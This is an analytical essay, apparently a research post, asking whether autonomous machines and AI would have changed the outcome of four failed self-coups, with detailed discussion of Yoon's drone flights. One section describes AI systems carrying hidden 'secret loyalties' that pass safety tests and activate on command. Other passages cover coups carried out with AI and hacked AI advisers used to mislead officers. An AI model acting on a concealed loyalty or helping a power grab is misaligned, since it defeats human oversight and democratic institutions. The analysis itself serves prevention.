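Armed forces already use AI in parts of planning and command. The US military's Maven system, a version of which NATO bought in 2025, combines information from satellites, drones and other sensors and helps staff identify targets. Similar tools could help plan troop movements and supplies. Such tools speed up work that otherwise takes a large staff, but the resulting orders still have to go to units, which at Level 2 contain people.

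A self-coup may also need little staff work, since the police chief's schedule in Seoul reportedly fitted on one page. AI could reduce the number of people needed for drafting and planning, which would make secrecy easier. It would be less help to officers who receive an unexplained order on the night and still have to work out what to do.

In Brazil, Bolsonaro lacked the consent of Freire Gomes and Baptista. One version of his decree ended mid-sentence. A language model could have finished it in seconds, but both men would presumably still have refused, because they objected to keeping Lula from taking office.

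## Whose orders the machines would follow

A president who wants to use drones still needs people to launch them. Yoon found such people in October 2024, when South Korean drones flew over Pyongyang about two months before he declared martial law. Those flights are the only documented use of unmanned aircraft in any of the four attempts, and the closest thing to a test of the third premise, that machines would have obeyed the president.

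### The flights over Pyongyang

North Korea said that drones from the South had dropped propaganda leaflets on Pyongyang on 3, 9 and 10 October. The South's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, at first issued a vague denial. His ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the flights. A special counsel later accused Yoon of sending more than ten drones in October and November, according to JURIST's *South Korea prosecutors seek 30-year sentence for ex-president* (2026).

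In June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years in prison each for benefiting the enemy and abusing their power, in a case over drone flights. Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026) reports that the judges thought the two men wanted to create a national emergency by provoking an armed attack or something nearly as serious. South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in wartime or a comparable emergency, so an attack would have given Yoon a much better legal case for declaring it. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of trash-carrying balloons that North Korea had sent south.

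On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court cut both sentences to 23 years. The appeal judges read the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the trial court had, as Park Tae-yeol (2026) explains in *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다*. They held that the danger of an armed clash did not by itself harm the country's military interests, and that prosecutors had not proved the defendants meant to leak secrets such as the drones' flight paths. They also treated the flights as one act that broke two laws, whereas the trial court had counted two separate crimes.

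Zhang and Sun (2026) report in *尹锡悦涉“无人机事件”案二审被判有期徒刑23年* that the judges still upheld the conviction for benefiting the enemy. According to The Korea Times, the judges agreed that Yoon had approved the operation to prepare the way for martial law, and said he believed he could use his authority as commander-in-chief "for political gains".

It is still unclear when Yoon decided on martial law. *Private Use of Military Power and Betrayal of the People* (Jang, 2026) notes that the court that convicted Yoon of insurrection thought he had decided only two days before declaring it, because he had prepared so badly. The drone rulings trace his intentions back to October. Both could be right if he spent the autumn creating a pretext that he had not yet decided to use.

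### How the drone commander complied

Kim Yong-dae, the general who led the Drone Operations Command, carried out the mission. The fullest account of how he did it comes from recordings of an active-duty officer, which a ruling-party lawmaker described in July 2025. Lee Chang-joon (2025), in *Drone commander felt pressure after receiving order of sending more drones*, reports that the command's staff planned the first flight and Kim gave it to battalion commanders he trusted. Yoon and the defence minister were pleased and told him to repeat the flight. Kim began to feel pressure, excluded most of his staff from later missions and told nobody below the rank of lieutenant colonel about them.

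The special counsel's team took the secrecy as a sign that Kim knew the missions were irregular and may have gone along reluctantly. He may also have kept them secret because they were covert flights over an enemy capital. Financial News quotes him denying that he ever received such orders from Yoon. That could be literally true, because *Drone command should disband* reports that investigators later alleged the order had reached him through the defence minister.

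A 2023 draft decree to set up the Drone Operations Command put it directly under the defence minister and listed psychological warfare among its tasks. To use it, Yoon therefore needed a loyal minister and a compliant general, who could pick everyone else. In December he needed hundreds of soldiers and police officers, most of whom had not been chosen for their loyalty.

There seems to be no public record of anyone at the command refusing to take part. But this order was much easier to obey than the orders in Seoul. The drones carried leaflets over a hostile country, the balloons gave a plausible reason for the flights, and no crew had to face the people below. Junior officers who did not know about a mission could not object to it. The flights are decent evidence that a small, secret, remote operation can get past human reluctance, but weak evidence that the same crews would have flown against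 their own parliament.

The small circle did not keep the operation secret for long either. One drone crashed in Pyongyang, North Korea published photographs of the wreckage, and an officer eventually talked. Investigators suspected that the command had falsified its records to hide the crash. *From Pyongyang drone flights to Marine's death* (Lee Si-jin, 2025) reports that the records showed two drones flying on 15 October, although one of them had apparently crashed six days earlier. Kim Yong-dae blamed "administrative shortcomings".

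The High Court gave him two and a half years, suspended for four (Choi 2026, *윤석열, ‘북한 무인기 작전’ 혐의 2심 징역 23년…7년 감형*). Kwak, who sent soldiers to the Assembly and says he then called them off, got nine years. The charges were different, but an officer given a similar order in future may notice the difference in sentences.

The crews obeyed and tensions rose sharply, but North Korea did not attack, so Yoon did not get the emergency he wanted. When he declared martial law in December, he had to justify it mainly with complaints about impeachments, budget cuts and "anti-state" lawmakers.

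### The people who remain

A larger fleet of Level 2 machines would leave several kinds of people between the president and the act:

| Person | What they control | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet commander | Permission to launch | The whole fleet may stay on the ground |
| Operator | One machine or a small group | A colleague may take over |
| Maintenance crew | Charging, repairs and weapons | Machines drop out over hours or days |
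| Network administrator | User accounts and communication links | Commanders and operators may lose access |
| Supplier | Updates, spare parts and sometimes servers | Depends on how long the system can run without the supplier |

Like soldiers at a door, operators are numerous, so losing one rarely matters, but the commander and the administrator are harder to do without.

This concentration helps a president most when his officers are likely to refuse, and can slightly hurt him when they are likely to comply. Suppose he needs eight out of ten officers, who decide independently. If each has a 50% chance of complying, he gets at least eight only about 5% of the time. If one such officer controls the whole force, his chance of success rises to 50%. But if each officer is 90% likely to comply, he gets at least eight of ten 93% of the time, compared with 90% if he relies on a single officer.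 Real officers watch one another rather than deciding independently, which narrows the difference between the two arrangements.

Even when machines enforce an order, people can still refuse it if they know what it is for and are able to stop it. An engineer can stop work on a robot but may not know what it will be used for. By the time robots are closing a parliament, a technician watching them knows what is happening but may have no way to switch them off.

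Although the junior officers in the drone command were on duty at the time, they were in the same position as the engineer because Kim Yong-dae had told them nothing. Secrecy can therefore do part of what autonomous machines would do, without AI.

### The commander's own choice

Whoever controls the machines can keep them from the president. Bolsonaro might have been able to use navy drones, because the navy's commander reportedly backed him, but probably not army or air force drones. He could have dismissed commanders for refusing, but he didn't do so when they refused him soldiers. South Korea comes closest to meeting the third premise, because its drone command answered to a minister who had helped plan martial law.

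A defence minister who could withhold a fleet of machines from the president could also use it without him. When García Samayoa backed Espina in Guatemala, he depended on officers and soldiers who might disagree with him. A minister who personally controlled thousands of machines might see no need to back someone like Espina. Davidson and colleagues count military officials among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, along with heads of state and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

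Their report recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. A president who is afraid of his generals has a selfish reason to accept that rule, since it would also protect him from an ambitious minister. But he would then need several people's cooperation to carry out a self-coup.

### Who counts as the president

A Level 3 force needs no commander, but it does need a way to identify the president. If its designers had tied obedience to the office, the vote in Lima at about 13:00 on 7 December 2022 should have moved control from Castillo to Boluarte. In practice, somebody would probably have had to change an entry in the system, and for an hour or two control of the force would have depended on that person.

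Guatemala would have been harder, because an administrator would have had to choose between Espina and the Constitutional Court. In June 1993 Espina claimed the presidency with the defence minister's support, and the court then ruled that he was disqualified.

The designers could instead tie obedience to a named person, so that no vote or ruling would change whom the machines obey. But the leader would have to get people to build him a personal army, and "obey me even after I leave office" is a much stranger request than "obey the commander-in-chief". Davidson and colleagues think a leader could get something close to this personal loyalty in a crisis, when there is less scrutiny. In one of their scenarios, a popular president openly demands AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it.

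### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Designers could also build machines that refuse illegal orders. In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI". As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises it, AI agents should reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. O'Keefe and colleagues start from the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. Human agents must obey the law whatever their employer tells them, and they are accountable if they break it.

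Davidson and colleagues want similar rules in government contracts and in the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. This would be a large change for armed forces. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that military AI systems were designed only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping them within the law.

The law is often in dispute during a self-coup, and a robot at a parliament's door would have only minutes to decide whether an order was legal. Peru's Constitutional Court did not reject Castillo's reading of the rules on confidence votes until May 2023. Two years after the Pyongyang flights, Korean judges still disagreed about which crimes the flights amounted to.

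South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by a majority vote, so even a valid declaration would have given Yoon no right to stop lawmakers from meeting. A machine with a narrow rule against blocking them could have refused his order without judging whether the declaration was valid.

Narrow rules can also obstruct lawful actions. A blanket rule against keeping legislators out of congress would have hindered Peru's President Vizcarra when he dissolved Congress in 2019, a decision the Constitutional Court later upheld.

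Intent is more of a problem. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws rely on human concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to AI systems. Here the machine would have had to work out the president's intent. A drone's software would have had a route to Pyongyang and a load of leaflets, and both could have been the same if Yoon had only wanted to respond to North Korea's balloons.

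A president may also try to create a real emergency, as the courts found Yoon did. If North Korea had shelled the South in October, a law-following system might well have treated martial law as constitutional. It would have needed information about who had provoked whom, which most South Koreans did not have at the time. A rule that protects parliament in every emergency would be more reliable than one that depends on whether the emergency is genuine.

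### Can the refusals last?

A government that controls its AI systems can retrain or replace them. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, though they think some would be hard for the leader to remove alone. Their examples are government oversight and terms of service that the supplier enforces through the technology itself.

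Retraining also takes time and involves people who may understand its purpose. A president who plans for years may manage it, but one who decides two days beforehand, as the insurrection court thinks Yoon did, has to use the machines as they are. Built-in refusals are therefore more useful against impulsive self-coups than against patient ones. Two of the four presidents, Castillo and Yoon, prepared badly.

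Armed forces could also reasonably object to weapons that refuse illegal orders. Commanders in a war need to know that a weapon will work, and an enemy could try to make it refuse by feeding it false evidence that an order was illegal. Davidson and colleagues think people may be reluctant to trust AI with such judgments, especially when the legal or moral questions are complicated.

One compromise would be to give the machines strict refusal rules for operations at home and looser ones abroad. That would protect a parliament without weakening the country's defence much, but it would not have stopped the flights over Pyongyang. It would also hinder the army in a civil war or an invasion, when it has to fight on its own territory.

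Testers would struggle to establish in advance how reliably any such system would refuse. They can give it obviously illegal orders and count the refusals, but they cannot stage a real constitutional crisis. A system could refuse every blatant order in a test and still carry out a vague one, like those that reached field commanders in Seoul. Davidson and colleagues also expect leaders to use AI to write convincing justifications. A soldier who receives one can at least phone a friend and ask what is happening outside.

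### What suppliers can do

A company that sells AI to a government can forbid certain uses in the contract. If the system runs on the government's own computers and needs nothing more from the company, the company has to rely on the government to comply and may not learn of a breach until much later. Brazil's intelligence agency bought its phone-tracking software for a security operation in Rio de Janeiro and then used it illegally for years. If the system instead depends on the company's servers, the company could cut it off within minutes.

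Under that second arrangement, a private company, perhaps a foreign one, could disable part of a country's defences because it disagreed with the government. Few defence ministries would accept that for weapons, though they might for planning or office software.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. This helps if no single supplier's machines could hold the capital for a night, because a leader attempting a self-coup would then need most of the companies to cooperate. If any one supplier's machines would be enough, having more suppliers could make a self-coup easier, since the leader could turn to the most accommodating company.

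### Secret loyalties

Somebody might build machines that appear to follow the president, a commander or the law but secretly serve another person. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty. An AI system with one would work normally and pass its safety tests until that person ordered it to act. They think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, who could have AI systems build in the loyalty without telling any employee. Each generation of systems could then pass it on to the next. Researchers have already built simple demonstrations of models whose aims stay hidden until a chosen moment. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would still be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but they expected it to become much easier as AI took over AI research. In one of their fictional scenarios, the head of a US government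 AI project disagrees with the president about a war and has the army's own robots surround the White House. A president who bought a robot army for a self-coup would therefore have to trust its makers at least as much as Bolsonaro had to trust his generals.

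## What a leader needs besides enforcement

Even if the machines work and obey the president, the argument still depends on its fourth premise, that nothing else would have stopped the attempt. Serrano had obedient police and soldiers at the gates of Congress and still lost power. A president also needs officers to believe he will win and large numbers of civilians to keep doing their jobs.

### Coups as coordination

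*Seizing Power* (2014), political scientist Naunihal Singh's study of coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, treats coups as coordination games, which he defines as situations in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers want to avoid a civil war and avoid being on the losing side, so they join whoever they expect the other officers to join. Other scholars had treated coups as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections, which go to the side with more support.

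Singh interviewed many officers who had lived through coups in Ghana, and most said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). If that is right, soldiers outside a parliament help a leader both by blocking the door and by convincing other officers who see them that the army is on his side.

Singh's other main case is Moscow in August 1991, where hardliners had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin's camp convinced the army and the public that troops were deserting the hardliners, who lost confidence and cancelled their attack on the parliament building. This was partly true. Sharp and Jenkins report in *The Anti-Coup* that the heads of the paratroops and the air force refused to take part, as did the commander of the KGB unit that was supposed to lead the attack.

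Singh's theory needs some adjustment for self-coups. He defines a coup attempt as an effort to overthrow the government (Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*), but a president attempting a self-coup already heads the government. Officers already obey him and expect their colleagues to do the same, which may help explain why so many self-coups succeed. His opponents, rather than the president, have to change what officers expect. The vote in Seoul probably did this, and so did the statements from Peru's Constitutional Court and armed forces.

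The theory also has weak points. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Singh found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, which he thinks is because other officers find them more credible. But Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, points out that senior officers may simply command more force. Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers were starting to lean towards a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

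### Three commanders

Suppose a president asks the heads of the army, navy and air force for support, and each wants to join only if at least one of the others does. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* models an army as officers with roughly this preference. Only two outcomes are stable: all three join, or none does. If two join, the third will want to as well, and anyone who joins alone will regret it. The same commanders with the same opinions could therefore all support the president or all refuse, depending on what they expect one another to do.

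In an invented example, joining is worth 1 to a commander if at least one of his two colleagues also joins and −3 if neither does, while staying out is worth 0. He should join if he thinks the chance that at least one colleague will join is above 75%. If each colleague joins independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)², which exceeds 75% when p is above 50%.

| What the commander knows | How likely each undecided colleague must be to join |
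|---|---|
| Both colleagues are undecided | More than 50% |
| One colleague has refused | More than 75% |
| Both are undecided, and the president has machines with an even chance of being as good as a colleague's support | More than about 29% |

When a commander refuses to take part in a self-coup, the leader loses that commander's troops, and other commanders who hear of the refusal become more reluctant to join.

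Brazil fits the example badly. The navy's commander had reportedly offered his support, which by the example's logic should have been enough for the army and air force commanders to join, but they refused. They may have thought the navy too small to protect them, or they may have been unwilling to join whatever anyone else did. The example leaves out officers who would refuse regardless, and a leader would find it much harder to win over an army with enough of them by appearing likely to succeed.

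### What a machine force would signal

Other officers who see robots arrive at parliament learn only that the president controls some robots, whereas if they see a battalion arrive, they learn that its commander has taken a side and probably expects others to follow.

That could still be enough to make them join. Machines would not change sides the way ten tank crews did outside the Russian parliament in 1991, so officers might decide that resistance was hopeless. The last row of the table shows that this effect greatly reduces the confidence commanders need in one another to join, even if they doubt that the machines are any good.

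But officers might also wonder why the president had not sent soldiers, and guess that the army had refused him. Suppose each of the three commanders thought his colleagues were 60% likely to join, and seeing the robots lowers that to 25%. All three now stay out, when they would have joined if there had been no robots. A force that could plainly defeat the whole army would not have this problem, because the officers' opinions would hardly matter. No Level 2 force is nearly that strong, so at that level the robots could make officers either more or less likely to join.

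Davidson argues on the AXRP podcast that a leader might not need most of the military's AI systems. If 10% were secretly loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. This is a problem for anyone who wants military AI to stand aside when the law is unclear, because that rule would stop most of the systems from defending parliament as well as from attacking it.

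AI could also mislead officers about one another. In a scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that everyone hears that a coup already has broad support.

### When civilians stop cooperating

Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action, argued that every political system depends on people routinely accepting it, and that they can withdraw that acceptance. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul 2025) describes how activists try to win over a government's "pillars of support", such as business, religious organisations, civic groups and the security forces.

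Sharp and Jenkins apply this to coups, including self-coups. They argue that seizing buildings does not give anyone control of a country, because administrators, judges, broadcasters and police still have to carry out the new ruler's orders. Securing their cooperation takes time even if nobody resists, which gives opponents a chance to organise.

Their clearest example is the Kapp Putsch. In March 1920 armed units of ex-soldiers and civilians occupied Berlin, the elected government fled, and the army stayed neutral. Civil servants would not cooperate with the new regime, qualified people turned down ministerial posts, the central bank refused to hand over funds, and a general strike paralysed the city. The leader, Wolfgang Kapp, fled to Sweden after five days. His forces killed several hundred people. Robots would not have helped him much, because he already had men willing to occupy buildings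 and shoot strikers.

Ten million workers in France joined a one-hour strike against the revolt of French generals in Algiers in April 1961, but much of the damage to the revolt came from inside the armed forces. Pilots flew two-thirds of the transport planes out of Algeria, soldiers stayed in their barracks, and orders went missing. Self-flying planes and automated delivery of orders would have removed some of these problems, but the generals would still have had to replace the government in Paris.

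Sharp and Jenkins call it naive to think that outside pressure could prevent or reverse an internal takeover. Guatemala is at least a partial exception, since the aid cuts helped turn business and the army against Serrano. But that was in 1993. Cebul thinks Western governments have since lost interest in promoting democracy, and the Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* reports that sanctions and public criticism have become weaker deterrents. A president who attempted a self-coup today might face less pressure from abroad.

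### How often protest works

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the best-known study of civil resistance, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) updates the data to cover 565 completed campaigns since 1900 that tried to bring down a government or win territorial independence. About 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

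Researchers have since challenged the statistics. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, suspects that the data miss many failed peaceful campaigns because these attract less attention than failed insurgencies. In his simulations, adding just one such campaign to the original sample was on average enough to overturn the main result. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, also find no clear basis for claiming that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, though they stress that this does not mean nonviolence backfires.

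The dispute is mostly about whether peaceful resistance works better than violence, and hardly anyone in Seoul or Guatemala City was choosing between the two. But if the data leave out failed peaceful campaigns, the 51% success rate is also too high.

Nonviolent campaigns also succeed less often than they used to. Chenoweth puts their success rate at 65% in the 1990s and below 34% since 2010. According to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* page, mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010. Chenoweth mostly blames the movements themselves, which have become smaller and rely too much on street protests and too little on strikes. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3% after 2010. Still, Chenoweth and Cebul note in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (2025) that some of that year's youth protests brought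 down governments.

Most of these campaigns faced established governments. A president on the second day of a self-coup is probably easier to remove, because officials and officers are not yet used to obeying him in his new role. I doubt crowds alone would remove him, though. Both Cebul and Chenoweth think protests work largely by causing defections, especially in the security forces. A leader with a loyal machine force would have much less to fear from security force defections, and protesters would have to rely more on strikes, banks and officials.

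### Could AI replace the civilians too?

Davidson and colleagues think sufficiently advanced AI could also defeat strikes, because a ruler could replace the strikers with AI systems and robots. They compare this to the "resource curse". Governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers and tend to become less accountable to them, and the same might happen to a government funded by taxes from AI companies.

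This view assumes that AI and robots are very capable, cheap and already in place. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But a president could not buy a replacement workforce the day a general strike began. The economy would already have to be automated, presumably for ordinary commercial reasons.

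Current AI could do a fair amount of the paperwork that Berlin's civil servants refused to do during the Kapp Putsch in 1920. It could not have made the central bank release the money, because that required permission.

Other kinds of cooperation are valuable only because people are free to withhold them. Software could have counted the votes in the election Serrano wanted, but the electoral tribunal's agreement would have mattered because the tribunal could refuse, as it did. A court's ruling or a foreign government's recognition matters for the same reason.

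I think the best reply on behalf of Davidson and colleagues is that a ruler who no longer needed workers or taxpayers might not care whether anyone accepted his elections. He would still care about foreign governments if his country imported its chips, fuel or food. But this is a Level 3 world, and none of the four countries was close to it at the time of the attempts.

### After a successful first night in Seoul

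Writers on South Korea disagree about how close Yoon came to succeeding. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* suggests that only the military's self-restraint stopped him. The Politic's *A Six-Hour Coup* reports Dongwon Lee's view that a successful self-coup is effectively impossible in today's South Korea. The reasons include the prison sentences given to former coup leaders in the 1990s, the break-up of secret societies in the army, and the damage to the country's image if soldiers used force on live television.

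These views conflict less if the first is about the night and the second about the following months. Soldiers willing to use force could probably have stopped the vote at 01:02. But the opposition would still have had its majority the next day, and lawmakers could have tried to meet again. Yoon would have had to keep stopping them, and his officers could have refused each time.

Yoon also seems to have prepared little for what would follow if martial law held. The Lowy Institute's *South Korea's president must resign* says he appeared to have no plan for how financial markets or the country's partners would respond. Most of the cabinet ministers who would have had to run the country under martial law had opposed it.

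But I don't find "effectively impossible" convincing, because a blocked vote would have made Yoon look like the winner. Officers who stalled while the outcome was uncertain might have started to obey, and some politicians in his party might have waited to see what happened.

I would guess that Yoon could have lasted for days or weeks after a successful first night, and that he had perhaps a one-in-five chance of still ruling a year later. Chin and Wright report a success rate for elected leaders that suggests a higher chance, but many of those leaders had more political support than Yoon, and many needed much less force.

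### More attempts and different plans

So far we have added automated enforcement to the four failed self-coups and kept everything else the same. But a president who had automated enforcement might behave differently, and this method cannot account for that.

Automated enforcement might make a leader more willing to attempt a self-coup. Capozza (2026) writes in *When Coups Win* that coups are "launched, not drawn", meaning that plotters move when the odds seem to justify the risk, so the success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. Suppose five presidents have chances of success of 80%, 65%, 50%, 35% and 20%, and each acts only if his chances are at least 70%. Only the first tries. If automated enforcement adds ten percentage points to everyone's chances, two try, at 90% and 75%. The average success rate of those who try barely changes, from 80% to about 83%, but the expected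 number of successful self-coups roughly doubles, from 0.8 to 1.65.

Automation's main effect might therefore be on presidents who have never dared to try. Davidson and colleagues make the related suggestion that many leaders would seize power only if a clear opportunity came along.

A president with loyal robots might also avoid a dramatic declaration like Yoon's. Davidson expects that such a leader would still benefit from looking legitimate, and so would use as little force as possible. The president could ignore one court ruling, then another, and use the robots only to send protesters home. This would be harder to resist than a televised decree, because no single event would make it clear to everyone that the time to resist had come.

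### How opponents would adapt

Opponents would adapt too. Legislators could arrange to meet and vote online in an emergency, as several parliaments did during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the members in Seoul had been able to vote from home, the soldiers at the Assembly would have had little to block. But the vote would then have depended on working networks and a reliable way to check who was voting, so an internet shutdown would have been much more useful to Yoon. A parliament that could meet both in person and online would be harder to stop.

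Legislators could also restrict automated enforcement in advance. Davidson and colleagues suggest, as a possibility, giving judges a veto over orders to military AI. Sharp and Jenkins want whole societies to prepare for coups as they prepare for foreign attack, with laws and training that make officials less likely to cooperate with a coup.

Generals would have their own reasons to object. Davidson and colleagues point out that a ruler with enough loyal AI could later replace even the people who helped him take power. In Capozza's model, officers who fear a purge act early instead of waiting to see who wins. Some generals might therefore block the purchase of a machine army, or move against the president before it arrived.

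All this depends on people noticing the danger in time. South Korea's automated border posts and Brazil's phone-tracking software both had ordinary justifications. A legislator who opposed either purchase because a president might one day use it against parliament would probably have struggled to persuade colleagues.

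## The four attempts replayed with more automation

Suppose each president had made the same attempt, on the same day and against the same opponents, but with more automation. The attempt counts as a success if he would still have been governing a year later with the powers he tried to take. The outcome is "unchanged" if his chance of success stays below about one in ten, "less certain" if it is between one in ten and one in two, and "probably changed" if it is better than even. Nobody can measure these chances, so the labels are judgements, and some are close calls.

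At Level 2, the machines operate within the ordinary chain of command, as South Korea's drones did. At Level 3, they follow only the president's orders. Each verdict includes the obstacle that would probably have mattered most.

| Attempt | Pivotal refusal | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | Officers and soldiers would not use serious force against lawmakers | Unchanged: soldiers still have to clear the chamber | Less certain: lawmakers can try again the next day | Probably changed: officials, business and allies may not cooperate |
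| Brazil, 2022 | The army commander rejected the draft decree | Unchanged: he still commands the army | Unchanged: he commands its machines too | Less certain: Bolsonaro has to sign, and his term is about to end |
| Peru, 2022 | The police and armed forces rejected the decree | Unchanged: no force acts on it | Unchanged: the same commanders control the machines | Less certain: Castillo has no plan and few allies |
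| Guatemala, 1993 | The army withdrew its support after a week | Unchanged: the army still withdraws | Unchanged: it takes the machines with it | Less certain: money and recognition run out |

At Level 1, Yoon had drones that could carry leaflets to Pyongyang, and Brazil's intelligence agency had a program that located phones, but neither tool could have cleared a parliament or changed a general's mind.

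### South Korea: why the minutes mattered

The Constitutional Court gave the most authoritative explanation of why Yoon failed when it removed him in April 2025. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. English translations differ on how strong this claim is. The Korea Herald's, reprinted in *SPECIAL NOTE*, says the vote happened "thanks to" these two things, while Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025) says it was "only possible" because of them. The judges raised the point only to say that it did not make Yoon's conduct less serious, so they had no reason to work out how much each cause contributed.

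The two causes are hard to separate. The Australian Institute of International Affairs describes people blocking armoured vehicles with their bodies, and argues that without the citizens the arrests might have succeeded before the vote. But a person can stop an armoured vehicle only if the driver is unwilling to run them over. Machines that did not stop for people would therefore have made the crowd less effective as well as replacing the soldiers. Most driverless vehicles in service do brake for pedestrians, so someone would have had to build or set a military one to keep going.

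Colonel Kim Moon-sang's refusal to clear the helicopters now looks less important than the usual account suggests. The radio transcript obtained by Kang and Kim shows a hold of about 12 minutes, compared with the 40-minute delay that Won credits to the colonel. The crews began preparing to take off at 22:55. The Capital Defense Command told them to wait at about 22:59 and let them into Seoul's airspace at about 23:11.

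Asia Business Daily gives another reason for the delay, the weather. Special forces had been on standby since just before 19:00 without knowing why, and assumed it was training. Because snow usually cancels training, the aviation unit neglected its preparations, and two airborne units reached the Assembly 48 minutes later than ordered. Kim's earlier refusals may also have slowed the crews before 22:59, so these accounts don't strictly contradict each other.

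If the refusals delayed the first soldiers by only 12 minutes, the soldiers would have landed at about 23:28 without that delay. If lawmakers arrived at a steady rate, about 75 would already have been there, compared with about 90 when the soldiers actually landed. The estimate of an even chance of preventing the vote assumed a landing at 23:00, so in this case it is too high, and one in four seems closer.

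Extra troops also arrived late for reasons unrelated to conscience. One helicopter went back to the base for more soldiers, waited 11 minutes while they slowly boarded, and reached the Assembly at 01:14, 12 minutes after the vote. Even without that wait, it would have arrived at about 01:03, still just after the vote.

So the most important refusal in the replay is the shared unwillingness to use serious force, and Level 2 machines would have removed only part of it. They could have scattered some of the crowd outside but could not have carried lawmakers out of the chamber unharmed. A fleet bought to fight North Korea would also have been poorly suited to the job. A US Air Force general described three uses to Stars and Stripes: overwhelming enemy defences with cheap drones, reducing the risk to pilots, and improving surveillance and targeting.

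Observers disagree about how much difference a modest improvement would have made. People who had seen earlier Korean coups told the South China Morning Post that Yoon's attempt fell apart because of poor planning and coordination. Machines given equally vague orders would not have fixed that. An expert in a 2026 CNN report carried by Egypt Independent thinks the planning was longer and more detailed than it first seemed, and that the country escaped "by the skin of the teeth". The expert's view makes the vote look easier to block, but it has little bearing on the following months.

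Suppose Level 2 machines had given Yoon a 60% chance of blocking the vote, and blocking it had given him a 20% chance of still ruling a year later. His overall chance of still ruling would then have been 12%, just enough to count as "less certain". Machines guaranteed to block the vote would have raised that chance only to 20%, unless they also helped him in the weeks that followed.

Level 3 machines would have helped in those weeks, mainly by making the vote less important. The vote did not physically stop anyone. According to ICONnect, a constitutional law blog, a South Korean president ignored an Assembly vote to lift martial law in 1952, but soldiers, police and officials accepted one in 2024.

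Yoon did not accept the vote straight away. At 01:16 he began a meeting of about half an hour in an underground room, and Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yonghyun Asked, "Can Troops Be Redeployed?"* reports that even after the vote, the defence minister asked about sending troops back in. By then the soldiers had started to leave. A force that obeyed only Yoon would have stayed if he told it to, so the race to get 151 lawmakers into the building would have mattered much less.

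The bleakest published judgement also applies at this level. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that South Korea might have fallen back into authoritarianism if the military had acted as instructed. That would have required the whole force to obey for as long as Yoon needed it, and Level 2 would not have given him that obedience.

The verdict of "probably changed" at Level 3 also depends on officials continuing to work for Yoon, and there is some evidence that they would have. In January 2026 a court found that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo had joined the rebellion believing it might succeed, Newsday reports. The Supreme Court has since sent his case back to a lower court, so that finding may not stand. Officials told Reuters that Han had opposed the plan beforehand. Both could be true if he thought martial law was a mistake but did not want to be on the losing side. The verdict would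 be less certain if most of the civil service had gone on strike or the United States had turned against Yoon.

### Brazil: a signature and a deadline

At Level 2, General Freire Gomes would have commanded the army's drones and robots, so his refusal would have kept them out of the self-coup too. The conclusion changes only if the president controls the machines without going through the army.

Even then, machines would have been a poor substitute for the general's consent. Jornal do Tocantins quotes Baptista as saying that the coup would "possibly" have gone through if Freire Gomes had agreed. His agreement would have given Bolsonaro troops, but it would also have given other generals a reason to follow, and judges and politicians would have had to reckon with an army that had taken sides. A robot force would not have shown any of them that the army supported the president.

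Bolsonaro also seems to have wanted the commanders' approval for its own sake. According to Brazil Reports, he promised at one meeting to update them on the draft, which he would have had less reason to do if he had needed only their soldiers. He might have hesitated even with a Level 3 force, because he would still have had to sign the draft himself and would still have gone to prison if the coup failed.

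Bolsonaro had little time left to hesitate, because Lula was due to take office on 1 January 2023, 18 days after the meeting at the Defence Ministry where both commanders refused to consider the document. None of the other three presidents was so close to the end of his term. Machines built to obey whoever held the presidency would have started obeying Lula on 1 January, unless they had accepted a decree that postponed the handover. They would have been useful to Bolsonaro for a couple of weeks, and only a force loyal to him personally could have kept him in office after that.

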